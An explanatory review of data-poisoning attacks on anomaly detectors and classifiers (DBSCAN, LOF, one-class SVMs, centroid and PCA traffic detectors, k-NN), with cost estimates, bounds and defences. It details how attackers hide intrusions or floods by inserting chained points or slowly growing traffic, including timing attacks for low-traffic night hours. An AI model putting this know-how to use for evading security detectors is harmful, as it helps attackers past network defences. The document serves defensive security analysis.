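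The tests used five datasets. The main one was KDD Cup '99, a collection of network connections with labelled intrusions, from which Bhargava drew 700 normal connections and ten examples of each of five types of intrusion. The minimum number of neighbours was 30 throughout, and the radius was 0.4 for some types of intrusion and 0.12 for others. Across the datasets, hiding an anomaly took inserted points amounting to about 6% of the training data on average, and at 5% the chance of escaping detection rose from zero to 80%. The estimate for an attacker who knows the data was close to these results, while the estimate for one who doesn't was higher.

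The figure of 6% reflects the settings more than DBSCAN itself. With α at 30, the 30 points needed for a single core point are already 4.3% of 700. The estimate doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so if the gap and the settings stayed the same, 42 points would also hide an anomaly among 70,000 clean points, where they would make up 0.06% of the data. Bhargava found the successful attacks with a greedy search, so the true minimum may be lower than 42.

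### New clusters, and a defence that adds false alarms

An attacker can pack points around the anomaly until it becomes a core point, which takes 29 inserted points when α is 30, regardless of the width of the gap. Bhargava dismisses this attack as easy to detect. It creates an additional cluster, which the defender can easily notice because every run of DBSCAN gives the number of clusters, whereas a chain leaves that number unchanged.

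In the example with a gap of 1.5, the chain needs 30 points, so avoiding a new cluster takes one additional point. By Bhargava's estimate, it would take 31. However, 28 of the chain's 30 points are nearly identical, which is also a visible feature.

As the cluster expands towards the anomaly, it also takes in some harmless points that DBSCAN used to flag by mistake, so the false-positive rate tends to fall. This helps to conceal the chain, because a defender who judges the detector by its false alarms would see an improvement.

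Bhargava's defence shifts every point by a small random amount and clusters the data again. A typical normal point has many neighbours on all sides, so it stays in its cluster. The anomaly is attached only by a narrow chain, so a small shift is more likely to detach it. Shifts of 11% on average were enough to expose the anomalies, but they also detached normal points, causing false alarms. The table gives false-positive rates for seven of the nine sets of anomalies. The first three are types of intrusion in the KDD data, and CICIDS2017 is a newer set of network traffic.

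| Anomalies | Before the attack | After the attack | With the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back | 2.4% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Teardrop | 2.4% | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| Ipsweep | 1.7% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Yahoo | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Thyroid | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Credit card | 1.6% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The defence does no harm on the thyroid data, but on CICIDS2017 it raises the number of false alarms per 10,000 harmless connections from 40 to 500. Few security teams could investigate that many. Reducing the radius t would also make the attack require more inserted points, but Bhargava rejects this because more harmless points would fall outside the clusters and cause false alarms. Jiang (2019) proves in *Robustness Guarantees for Density Clustering* that a simple modification of DBSCAN is robust to some contamination of the data.

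### Two other anomaly detectors

Bhargava ran similar tests on two detectors that don't use clusters. The local outlier factor (LOF) flags a point if its surroundings are much less crowded than those of its β nearest neighbours. With β at 20, as in the tests, 20 points placed around the anomaly would be enough to make its surroundings about as crowded as its neighbours'. The attacker needed well under 20 in the tests, or 1.4% of the training data on average, because they could use clean points already nearby.

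A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data and leaves at most a fixed fraction of the training points outside. If the attacker adds enough points more extreme than the anomaly they want to hide, the new points fill that fraction and the boundary expands to include the anomaly. This strategy required adding points equal to 1.22% of the training data on average, or 0.76% (about five points in 700) when the attacker optimised the position of each point.

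By these figures, DBSCAN is about eight times as robust as the one-class support vector machine. But the analyst chooses α and β, which were 30 and 20 here. With α at 10, the estimate for DBSCAN would be a third as large. A fairer ranking would compare the three detectors at settings that produce the same false-positive rate. The rates in Bhargava's tests were mostly between 1% and 5%, but they weren't equal.

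Bhargava also checked whether points made for one detector would fool another. Points that had hidden anomalies from DBSCAN also hid them from LOF in every trial for seven of the nine sets of anomalies. Against the one-class support vector machine, they succeeded in at most two trials out of ten, although the attack used about eight times as many points as an optimised attack on that detector needs. The number of inserted points therefore measures a detector's robustness only when the attacker has placed them to fool that detector. Bhargava concludes that a defender could make the attack harder by running different kinds of detectors together.

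### Designed points against random ones

Experiments that insert the same number of points at random show most clearly how much placement matters. Biggio and colleagues made this comparison for single-linkage clustering, which security tools often use. This method starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, where the distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members. These mergers form a tree. Cutting the tree at some distance undoes all mergers made at greater distances and gives the final clusters.

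Single-linkage clustering has no requirement like α, so a line of single points is always enough to join two clusters. If the cut is at a distance of 0.4, three points bridge a gap of 1.5, where DBSCAN with α = 30 needs 30. Biggio and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to single-linkage's reliance on the closest pair of points. They expect methods based on averages or density to resist poisoning better, though they didn't test any.

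They let the attacker insert at most m points, all within the range of values in the clean data, and assume the attacker has full knowledge of the data and the algorithm. (Their other attack, which disguises existing samples, limits how far each sample may move.) They base the measure of damage on the number of pairs of clean points that the attack separates into different clusters or brings together in the same one. The attacker adds one point at a time, always in the middle of a link that the cut has severed.

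The defender is idealised too. After each insertion, the clustering algorithm chooses the cut that best reproduces the original clusters, which no real algorithm could do without knowing them. The same points could therefore do more damage in practice.

In these experiments, bridges mostly broke clusters up instead of merging them. A point in the middle of a gap of 1.5 lets the two clusters join at a distance of 0.75. To keep them apart, the algorithm has to move the cut below 0.75, which breaks up any cluster held together by longer links. The fragments were usually closer to the original clusters than the merged cluster was.

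The table gives the number of final clusters into which the most fragmented original cluster was split, averaged over five runs. A value of 1 means that no original cluster was split. The shares are poisoned shares, so the total includes the inserted points.

| Data | Clean points | Inserted points | Poisoned share | Random points | Best bridging attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, two features | 80 | 20 | 20% | 1.15 | 3.85 |
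| Malware traffic, six features | 475 | 25 | 5% | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| Handwritten digits, 784 features | 990 | 10 | 1% | 1.00 | 34.0 |

On the malware data, 25 random points did no damage. Each became its own cluster, and the clean samples stayed in their original clusters. The same number of bridging points increased the number of clusters from about 9 to between 20 and 25. Random points had some effect on the artificial data, probably because a random point in a small two-dimensional box has a fair chance of landing between two clusters. That chance is negligible for the image data, which has 784 features, and the random images looked like noise.

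The digits were nevertheless the most fragile of the three under the designed attack. Inserting two images, a poisoned share of 0.2%, was enough to raise the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the most that the experiment allowed. One image looked like a cross between a 0 and a 6, and the other like a cross between a 1 and a 6. The clusters probably broke up because, in data with so many features, the distance between neighbouring images of the same digit is not much smaller than the gap between digits. A bridging image that halves the gap then forces the cut below nearly all the links inside the clusters. The fragments hardly mixed different digits, so an analyst could still have recognised what each one contained.

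How the attacker chooses each point also affects the result. On the malware data, the obvious method, which tries every candidate and keeps the one that does the most immediate damage, scattered a cluster over only 1.49 final clusters. The best method scattered one over 2.76 with the same 25 points. It favoured links between large clusters even when one point wasn't enough to bridge them, which increased the damage several points later. A search that looks only one point ahead misses such attacks, so an analyst who used one to find the minimum number of points would overestimate it.

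In these experiments, the attacker chose feature values freely within the allowed range. In the later attack by Biggio and colleagues against Malheur, every inserted point has to be working malware, so the attack only adds actions to existing programs. Even so, inserted samples amounting to 3% could completely subvert the clustering.

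## How does the cost change when an anomaly detector keeps learning?

If an anomaly detector keeps learning from new data, an attacker can move it in small steps by inserting points that it accepts as normal. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move the detector if it keeps all its old data, but only in proportion to the distance if old data lose their influence. Clean data that arrive during the attack can even make a target unreachable, however many points the attacker inserts.

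### The centroid detector

A centroid detector computes the mean of its training points and accepts a new point if it lies within a radius R of that mean (in this section, R does not stand for detection risk). It then updates the mean with each point it accepts and discards each point it flags. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the first analysis of this detector to work by Nelson in 2005 and by Nelson and Joseph in 2006. That work addressed a problem that arose in designing virus and intrusion detectors.

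The detector updates its mean as it learns but keeps its radius fixed. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, consider a fixed radius realistic because operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms. A radius that adapted to the data would also let the attacker poison the radius as well as the mean.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a program whose features lie 3R from the mean. The mean has to move 2R towards it. In general, a target at distance L requires a move of D = L − R.

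This detector discards any point farther than R from the mean, so the attacker can't insert files with the highest possible score from the start, as they could with the crude detector in the first section. The most effective point that the detector will accept lies exactly R from the mean, in the direction of the target. Adding that point moves the mean and the boundary slightly, so the next point can lie slightly farther out. The attacker must therefore know the mean at every step. Kloft and Laskov assume that they do, since anyone who can observe the same traffic as the detector can estimate its mean.

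### When the detector keeps all its data

Suppose the detector starts with n clean points and the attacker supplies everything that arrives afterwards. When the attacker inserts the i-th point, it becomes one of n + i points, so it moves the mean by R/(n + i). After m insertions, the mean has moved by

D = R × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)].

The sum in brackets is never more than ln(1 + m/n), and it is very close to that when n is large. Solving for m gives

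m ≥ n(e^(D/R) − 1).

If the dataset starts with 1,000 clean points, the attacker needs about 6,400 points to move the mean by 2R and about 147,000 to move it by 5R. The first R takes about 1,700 points, the second about 4,700 and the fifth about 94,000, because every accepted point makes the mean harder to move. Each shift of R multiplies the size of the dataset by about 2.7.

Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006. The derivation here follows a shorter proof by Kloft and Laskov, who also note that inserting the most effective point at each step is the best strategy over the whole attack. The step size depends only on how many points the detector holds, so the attacker gains nothing by inserting less effective points early on.

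Unlike the DBSCAN formulas in the last section, this formula gives a lower bound, so a defender can rely on the attack needing at least that many points. The number of points needed to move the mean a given distance is proportional to the amount of clean data, so the ratio m/n describes the attack better than m does.

Kloft and Laskov nevertheless consider the result of little practical use, because a detector that never discards old data can't keep up with real changes in the data. Once it holds a million files, 1,000 files of a legitimate new type can move its mean by at most 0.001R. A working detector therefore has to discard old data.

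### When old data lose influence

Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that always holds n points and removes one whenever it accepts another. They consider four rules for what to remove:

- average-out: the detector subtracts a copy of the current mean, so that every old point loses a little influence
- random-out: it removes a point at random
- oldest-out: it removes the point that has been there longest
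- nearest-out: it removes the point closest to the new one.

Under average-out, a point on the boundary moves the mean by exactly R/n every time, because the detector never gets heavier. The number of points is therefore

m = nD/R.

With n = 1,000, this gives 2,000 points for a move of 2R and 5,000 for 5R. Random-out gives the same result on average.

Kloft and Laskov treat oldest-out as essentially equivalent to average-out. Under both rules, the number of points needed grows linearly with the distance the mean moves in the long run, but oldest-out requires fewer points. At first, each point the detector removes is a clean one near the original mean, behind the current mean, so removing it pushes the mean further forward. By the time the attacker has replaced all n clean points, the mean has moved about 1.7R, compared with R under average-out. From then on, it moves about 2R for every n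 points, because the newest point always lies R ahead of the mean, and the mean of the last n points takes about n/2 more insertions to reach that position.

The table gives the approximate number of points needed when n is 1,000 and the attacker supplies all the new data.

| Distance to move | All data kept | Average-out | Oldest-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18R | 197 | 180 | 166 |
| R | 1,720 | 1,000 | 690 |
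| 2R | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 5R | 147,400 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

Under the nearest-out rule, each new point replaces the point most similar to it. Kloft and Laskov couldn't derive a formula for this rule, so they simulated it with 100 points and 500 insertions, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions. The mean moved at a steady rate, even though replacing a point with a similar one should change little and so seems harder to exploit. In two dimensions, the mean moved about as far in total as it does in a detector that keeps all its data. In 100 dimensions, it moved even faster than under average-out.

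They explain this with a rough geometric argument. Each existing point is the nearest neighbour for some region around it, and the attacker inserts the new point at the edge of that region. If the regions fill the ball of radius R evenly, each has a radius of about

R × (1/n)^(1/d),

where d is the number of dimensions. For 100 points, that is 0.1R in two dimensions and 0.95R in 100. In high dimensions even the nearest point is far away, so replacing it moves the mean nearly as far as the other rules allow.

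A larger window makes the attack slower under any of these rules. With n = 10,000, a move of 2R takes 20,000 points under average-out, but the detector also takes ten times as long to adjust to a legitimate change.

### Real exploits lie close to the boundary

The first row of the table matters most in practice. In an earlier version of the same paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) measured how far a centroid detector's mean would have to move before the detector accepted each of 20 kinds of attack on web servers. They trained the detector on counts of the three-byte sequences in each of 1,000 harmless requests recorded at a German research institute, and set its radius R to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The distances ranged from 0.058R to 0.179R.

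At such distances, discarding old data makes little difference. Moving the mean by 0.179R takes about 196 points if the detector keeps all its data and 179 under average-out. Exponential growth in the number of points needed protects the detector only against targets well outside the boundary, and none of these exploits was that far out.

Kloft and Laskov also ran the poisoning attack against a detector with 250 training points and the nearest-out rule. The attacker had to replace at most 35% of the points, or about 88, before the detector accepted the exploit. The mean moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts. They attribute the slower movement to the difficulty of turning the ideal point into a real web request, since not every combination of features corresponds to a valid string of bytes. Their workaround made the requests much longer. They acknowledge that such requests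 are conspicuous, but didn't include this in the cost.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker supplies every new point. On a working web server, harmless requests also arrive, and they pull the mean back towards where it started.

Let ν be the probability that the next point comes from the attacker. Suppose the detector uses average-out and the mean is already a distance D from its starting point. With probability ν, the next point moves the mean forward by R/n. With probability 1 − ν, a clean point arrives and moves it back by D/n on average. The two effects cancel when νR = (1 − ν)D, which gives a ceiling of

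D = R × ν / (1 − ν).

The pull from clean points grows with distance while the attacker's push stays the same, so on average the mean approaches this ceiling but doesn't pass it. The ceiling is 0.053R if the attacker supplies 5% of the traffic, 0.25R at 20%, and R at 50%. Moving the mean by 2R would take more than two thirds of the traffic, and moving it by 5R would take more than five sixths.

Kloft and Laskov (2010) conclude in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* that an attack fails "even with an arbitrarily large effort" if the attacker supplies less than the necessary share of the traffic. An attacker who supplies 9% cannot move the mean by 0.1R on average, however many points they send. The next table gives the expected number of inserted points needed to move the mean that far when n is 1,000, and the total number of points that arrive in the meantime.

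| Attacker's share | Inserted points | All arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 105 | 210 |
| 20% | 128 | 640 |
| 10% | 256 | 2,560 |
| 9.5% | 320 | 3,370 |
| 9% | no number is enough | – |

A budget of 300 points is therefore enough at a share of 10% but not at 9.5%. The same ceiling applies if the detector keeps all its data, but the mean approaches it more slowly.

The ceiling limits the average result over many attacks, but in any single attack the mean fluctuates around its expected path and might briefly cross a threshold just above the ceiling. Kloft and Laskov prove that these fluctuations vanish as the window grows and the attack continues, but with a window of 100 points a defender would want some margin between the ceiling and the threshold.

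For the 20 kinds of web attack, the attacker had to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation to check the largest value, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

The number of requests an attacker needs to reach a 15.2% share depends on how busy the site is. If the site gets a million harmless requests a day, the attacker would have to send about 180,000 a day, but if it gets 1,000, about 180 would be enough. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating enough traffic on a highly visible site would cost far too much for an attacker who wants to make money.

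That argument depends on a steady flow of harmless requests, and web traffic often falls at night. Suppose a site receives 1,000 harmless requests a minute by day and 100 a minute at night, and an attacker sends 20 a minute throughout. The attacker's share is 2% by day but 17% at night, which is more than any of the tested exploits required. With a window of 1,000 points, the mean would move 0.179R in about 23 minutes. An analyst should calculate the share over the period in which the detector replaces its data, because a daily average can hide the hours when an attack would work.

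### False alarms as a limit on the attacker

The ceiling also assumes that the detector accepts every clean point. As the mean moves, some clean points on the side it is moving away from fall outside the boundary, and the detector flags and discards them. They no longer pull the mean back, so the attacker's share of the accepted points rises and the mean can move faster.

Those discarded requests are false alarms, however, and a defender can watch for them. Kloft and Laskov propose that if the false-positive rate exceeds a limit α, the defender should restore an earlier, safe version of the detector and temporarily stop it learning. They count the attack as a failure if this happens. Assuming that clean points are distributed symmetrically around their mean, they prove that the expected distance is at most

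R × [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

With α = 0, this equals the earlier ceiling. A strict limit on false positives restores most of the protection. For an attacker with 10% of the traffic, a limit of 0.5% raises the ceiling only from 0.111R to 0.117R, while a limit of 2.5% raises it to 0.140R.

A limit on the false-positive rate that is too strict would trigger resets when nothing is wrong. In Kloft and Laskov's experiments, the normal rate was 0.1%, and they chose a limit of 0.5% after recording how high the rate rose when attackers controlled different shares of the traffic. They estimated the rate on 500 harmless requests they had set aside, so 0.5% amounted to two or three requests. A working system would need a much larger sample to tell 0.1% from 0.5% reliably. They suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours and estimating the rate on them before letting the detector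 learn from them.

The defender also has to know which flagged requests were harmless, so somebody has to check them or maintain a trusted sample. If that sample gets out of date, a legitimate change in traffic could look like an attack and trigger a reset.

### Fewer points or fewer rounds

Many detectors retrain at intervals, for example once a week, instead of after every point. An attacker can then save time by inserting more points before each retraining.

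All the points added in one round have to lie within *R* of the detector's mean at the start of that round. If the detector holds *N* points and the attacker adds *a* points, the mean moves by at most *Ra*/(*N* + *a*). This is always less than *R*, so moving the mean by 5*R* takes at least six rounds, however many points the attacker adds in each.

The attacker also has to avoid inserting too many points early on, because a detector that keeps all its data becomes harder to move with every point. Barreno and colleagues worked out the best schedule for an attacker who supplies all the new data, building on Nelson's analysis. The dataset should grow by the same factor in every round. They give the resulting bound for a detector that starts with no clean data. The same argument with n clean points and T rounds gives

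m = n × [(T / (T − D/R))^T − 1], where T must be greater than D/R.

As T increases, this falls towards the earlier n(e^(D/R) − 1). With 1,000 clean points, the approximate numbers are as follows.

| Rounds | Points to move 2R | Points to move 5R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 11,900 | impossible |
| 10 | 8,300 | 1,023,000 |
| 20 | 7,200 | 314,000 |
| 50 | 6,700 | 193,000 |
| No limit | 6,400 | 147,000 |

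Spreading the attack over more rounds saves the largest share of points when the target is distant. Taking 20 rounds instead of 10 saves more than two thirds of the points for a move of 5R and about an eighth for a move of 2R.

An attacker needs far fewer points when the detector starts with no clean data. With no limit on rounds, the bound found by Barreno and colleagues then falls to e^(D/R − 1), or about 55 points for a move of 5R. The attacker's first point moves the mean easily because no earlier data hold it in place.

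If points were the only cost, the attacker would always choose the last row, inserting one point per round. With weekly retraining, moving the mean by 2R would then take more than 120 years. The detection risk formula from the section on exposure also ignores time. An analyst therefore has to limit the attack's duration or count it as a cost. Attackers usually have a deadline, since a software flaw they want to exploit may be fixed within months, and a longer attack gives the defender more opportunities to notice it.

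An attacker may also gain very little by waiting if clean data keep arriving. Suppose the detector retrains each week on that week's data alone, and the attacker supplies 10% of them. On average, the mean has moved by 0.1R after one week and 0.11R after two, and it never moves beyond 0.111R. If the attacker supplies half of the data, the mean has moved by 0.5R after one week, 0.75R after two and 0.875R after three. Waiting therefore helps an attacker much more when they supply a large share of the data.

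### Added traffic instead of added points

Some detectors receive the same number of data points whatever the attacker does. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies one that monitors a backbone network, the high-capacity links that carry traffic between cities. The detector records the volume of traffic on every link every five minutes, and each set of volumes is one data point, so a week always has 2,016 points. The attacker sends extra traffic through the network, which changes these points without inserting any, so the paper measures cost by the volume of added traffic.

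The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions were enough to describe most of the normal variation. The detector flags a five-minute interval if too much of its traffic doesn't fit them. The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic later without triggering an alarm. During the training week, they send varying amounts of extra traffic along the route the flood will take, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

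Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 entry and exit points. They trained the detector on one week of traffic, then simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval of the next week. They compared attackers with different amounts of information. One added traffic at random. Another could see the traffic on the link where its traffic entered the network, and added more whenever that link was busy. A third could see every link and knew the future traffic, which no real attacker could know.

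Without poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of the floods. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that the attacker who could see one link doubled this rate by adding 4% to the average traffic along the route. Adding 10% raised it to 24%. In the 2009 paper, the attacker who could see everything raised the rate to 38% by adding 10%, and to more than 90% by adding larger amounts. The amount of traffic an attacker must add therefore depends heavily on what the attacker knows, just as the number of inserted points did for clustering.

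According to the paper, 30% more traffic would give the attacker a 90% chance of evasion but would probably attract attention. The attacker therefore has a reason to spread the attack over several weeks.

In the slow version, which Rubinstein and colleagues call Boiling Frog, the attacker begins with a small amount of extra traffic and increases it each week. At the end of the week, the detector discards the intervals it flagged and retrains from scratch on the rest. It learns to treat the extra traffic it missed as normal, so the detector tolerates slightly more the following week. The 2008 paper reports a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks of 5% weekly growth in traffic.

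Whether this is less likely to be detected than a single burst depends on which quantity the operator watches. If the 5% increases compound, the extra traffic is 5% of an ordinary week's traffic on the route in the first week, about 10% in the second and about 16% in the third, which adds up to about 31%. An operator who compares each week with the last would see increases of only 5%, much less than a burst of 30%, while one who compares the third week with a fixed baseline would see an increase of about 16%.

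*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares four schedules, in which the amount of poisoning grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two fastest greatly increased the number of floods the detector missed within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to achieve the same result but were harder to notice. The attacker faces the same tradeoff with the centroid detector, except that visibility there depends on the number of points rather than the amount of traffic.

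A defender can make poisoning harder by changing how the detector measures variation. Using more principal components didn't help. Rubinstein and colleagues instead replaced the variance, which a few extreme intervals can inflate, with a measure based on the median, which has a higher breakdown point than the mean. They also made the alarm threshold less sensitive to extremes. The resulting detector performed about as well as the original on clean traffic, and poisoning affected it much less.

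The 2009 paper tested the slow attack on simulated traffic because the real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next. The simulated traffic followed the same weekly pattern, apart from random variation and occasional anomalies. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that this should have been an easy case for the detector, so its failure is strong evidence of a weakness. Steady traffic also makes gradual growth easier for an operator to spot, whereas a 5% increase might look like ordinary growth on a network whose traffic changes from week to week.

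## Can the minimum number of points be calculated or guaranteed?

Researchers can calculate the exact minimum number of points only for very simple learners or very small datasets. Otherwise they can only bound it from above and below. An attack that succeeds with m points proves that the minimum is at most m. To prove that the minimum is higher than m, researchers have to show that every possible set of m points fails. The exponential bound for the centroid detector has such a proof, but the DBSCAN estimates don't, and a better arrangement of the points halved one of them.

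### Reading a failed attack as a safety margin

Suya and colleagues ran two attacks on the same kind of classifier, a logistic regression trained on 15,682 census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker wanted it to classify one group of low earners as high earners. An older method, the KKT attack, inserted 1,630 records, and the classifier still got 95.8% of the group right. Increasing the number of inserted records from 326 to 1,630 lowered accuracy on the group by only about two percentage points.

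Suya and colleagues' own attack inserted 1,630 records, about 10% of the clean data, and left only 0.5% of the group correctly classified. With 978 records it left 34%. The KKT attack did badly with 1,630 records because the optimisation problem it has to solve becomes very hard for logistic regression, regardless of how robust the classifier is. An analyst who saw only the KKT results might therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier can easily withstand that many inserted records.

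### A lower bound for a chosen model

Suya and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of points an attacker must insert to make training produce a chosen target model θ*. Training selects the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and inserted points, so no other model can have a lower total loss than θ*. If another model θ fits the clean data better than θ* does, the inserted points have to make up the difference, and each point can contribute only a limited amount. For example, if θ's total loss on the clean data is 500 lower than θ*'s, and each inserted point can reduce that gap by at most 2, the attacker needs at least 250 points.

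Many learners also add a penalty for complicated models. The bound then becomes

m ≥ [L(θ*) − L(θ) + nC(R(θ*) − R(θ))] / [M(θ) + C(R(θ) − R(θ*))],

where

- m and n are the numbers of inserted and clean points
- L(θ) is the total loss of model θ on the clean points
- R(θ) is the penalty on θ, and C is its weight
- M(θ) is the most by which the loss of θ can exceed the loss of θ* on any one point the attacker may insert.

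Every rival model gives a valid lower bound, so the analyst looks for the one that gives the highest. Suya and colleagues retrain the model after each insertion in their attack and use these intermediate models as rivals.

For the crude detector from the first section, the bound is exact. An average is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the data, so the argument applies without a penalty term. Suppose the target is an average of 1. With the clean average of 0 as the rival, the gap on the 1,000 clean files is 1,000. Each inserted file with a score of 10 offsets 10² − 9² = 19 of this gap, so the attacker needs at least 53 files. A rival of 0.5 raises the bound to 82, and a rival of 0.999 raises it to 112, which is the true minimum.

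A filter lowers M(θ) by excluding the most effective points. If the defender discards every file that scores above 5, the bound rises from 112 files to 250, the number already calculated for files that score 5.

The table compares the bound with the number of points that Suya and colleagues' attack used on linear support vector machines with no outlier filter. Each bound is for the model that the attack actually produced.

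| Data and goal | Points used | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census records, one low-income group | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s, 5% error | 1,737 | 874 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s, 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Photos of dogs and fish, 10% error | 32 | 15 |
| Photos of dogs and fish, 30% error | 169 | 83 |

On the census records, the attack used only 12% more points than the bound, so no attack on that model could succeed with many fewer. On the photos it used about twice as many points as the bound, so the attack may use more than it needs, or the bound may be too low. Suya and colleagues report no bounds for logistic regression because they can only approximate M(θ) in that case. If the estimate were too small, the bound would be too high and a defender could not rely on it.

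### Many models can serve the attacker

The bound applies to one target model, but an attacker usually wants a result that many models would give. In the crude detector, raising the average to 5 takes 1,000 files. If an attacker only needs the average to reach 1, a defender who calculated the bound for 5 would overestimate the detector's robustness almost ninefold.

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) warn that the number of points their attack needs depends on the target model it uses. The attack aims to make the classifier get at least half of a group wrong. In one example, it needed 87 points with one target model and 647 with another for the same group. The target that needed fewer points had the lower loss on the clean data, which drives the numerator of the bound.

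Rose and colleagues attacked about 15,000 groups, trying several target models for each, and recorded the lowest bound among those models. This bound applies only if the attacker has to choose one of the same models. The attack succeeded with fewer points than the bound in a few cases and came close to it in most, which suggests to them that an attack needing far fewer points would have to use a target model they hadn't considered.

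### A bound from differential privacy

A learner is ε-differentially private if its training is random enough that changing any one training item multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Computer scientists developed this property to protect privacy, since a model can reveal little about a person whose record hardly affects it.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, show that the same property limits poisoning. An attacker who changes k items can make the changes one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of the outcome they want by at most e^ε, so all k together multiply it by at most e^(kε). To multiply the probability by τ, the attacker therefore needs

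k ≥ (1/ε) × log τ.

A changed item can be one that the attacker adds, deletes or alters, so the bound covers inserted points.

Suppose a private malware detector misses a certain program in 1% of training runs, and the attacker wants it to miss the program in 50%. Then τ is 50 and log τ is 3.91. The attacker has to change at least 40 items if ε = 0.1, and at least 4 if ε = 1.

The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, but a larger dataset needs less randomness to reach a given ε. In the crude detector, one file among 1,000 can move the average by about 0.02, and making the average private at ε = 0.1 takes random noise with a typical size of 0.2. One file among a million can move the average by only 0.00002, so the same amount of noise gives ε = 0.0001, and the attacker in the example would need about 39,000 changes.

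This bound applies directly to the attacker's goal, unlike the bound for a chosen model, but obtaining it reduces the accuracy of the defender's model. A weaker version of differential privacy lets each probability rise by a further small amount δ. Under this version, a finite number of changes may be enough for the attacker to reach the goal with certainty, which the strict version rules out. Ma and colleagues tested attacks on private learners and found the attacks less effective than the bound allows, so the true minimum number of points may be well above the bound.

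### When the best attack is hard to find

Nearest-neighbour classification gives a new point the most common label among its k closest training points. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2022) considers an attacker who has a list of target points and inserts training points to change as many of their labels as possible.

When k is 1, each target has a ball around it that reaches as far as the nearest training point. A point inserted anywhere inside the ball becomes the target's new nearest neighbour and sets its label, so the best place for a single point is where the most balls overlap. Vartanian and colleagues prove that finding this place is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The difficulty comes from the number of features. With two features,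 an exact search takes time that grows only with the cube of the number of points.

An attacker can do a lot of damage without finding the best attack. Vartanian and colleagues' greedy method looks for one good point at a time and stops when its time runs out. They tested it on classifiers trained on 10,000 images of digits or 6,000 motion-sensor recordings. Ten inserted points changed the labels of more than half of the 50 targets on average.

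Computational hardness protects very little against poisoning, because it concerns the worst cases, which may be rare, and rules out only a guarantee of finding the best attack. It is a bigger problem for the defender, who has to rule out every attack with m points, than for the attacker, who needs to find only one that works.

Their defence supports the same point. Reducing the digit images from 784 features to 32 made the attack between 12% and 26% less effective and raised the classifier's error by less than one percentage point. Having fewer features also makes the best attack easier to compute in the worst case, but the defender was still better off because the best attack does less damage.

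The greedy method can give the defender a guarantee. If k is 1 and each step finds the best single point, the method changes at least 63% as many targets as the best possible attack with the same number of points. For example, if it changes 25 targets with ten points, no attack with ten points can change more than 39, so changing 40 takes at least 11 points. The guarantee weakens quickly as k grows, to 21% when k is 5.

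### Bounds from both sides

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, count changed labels instead of inserted points. They look for the smallest number of labels an attacker would have to change so that some straight boundary fits all the resulting labels and puts a chosen test point on the wrong side. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so they calculate a range for it. They get the lower end by splitting the data into small parts, solving each exactly and adding up the results.

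The range between the lower and upper bounds is often too wide to be useful. On 80,136 census records, the average lower bound was 87 labels and the average upper bound was 2,542. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound was below one label.

Gupta and colleagues' definition also differs from a real attack because it requires the boundary to fit every label after the changes, while a trained classifier usually gets some training labels wrong. On messy data, their count includes labels that the classifier would not have fit anyway, so a real attack could succeed with fewer changes than their lower bound. Changing the labels behind the upper bound doesn't guarantee success either. On the census records, it produced the wanted classification for only a third of the test points.

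*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap between known attacks and proven limits for very small problems. It writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. As the solver runs, it tracks the best attack found so far and a proven limit on the damage any attack could do. When the attack's damage equals that limit, the attack is optimal and the limit is exact.

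With 100 training points and an hour of computing, the solver found an exact limit only for attacks that changed at most five labels. For larger attacks, its limit was valid but not exact. The guarantee also holds only for one random seed and one order of the training data. It covers points that the attacker modifies or replaces, but does not cover points they add.

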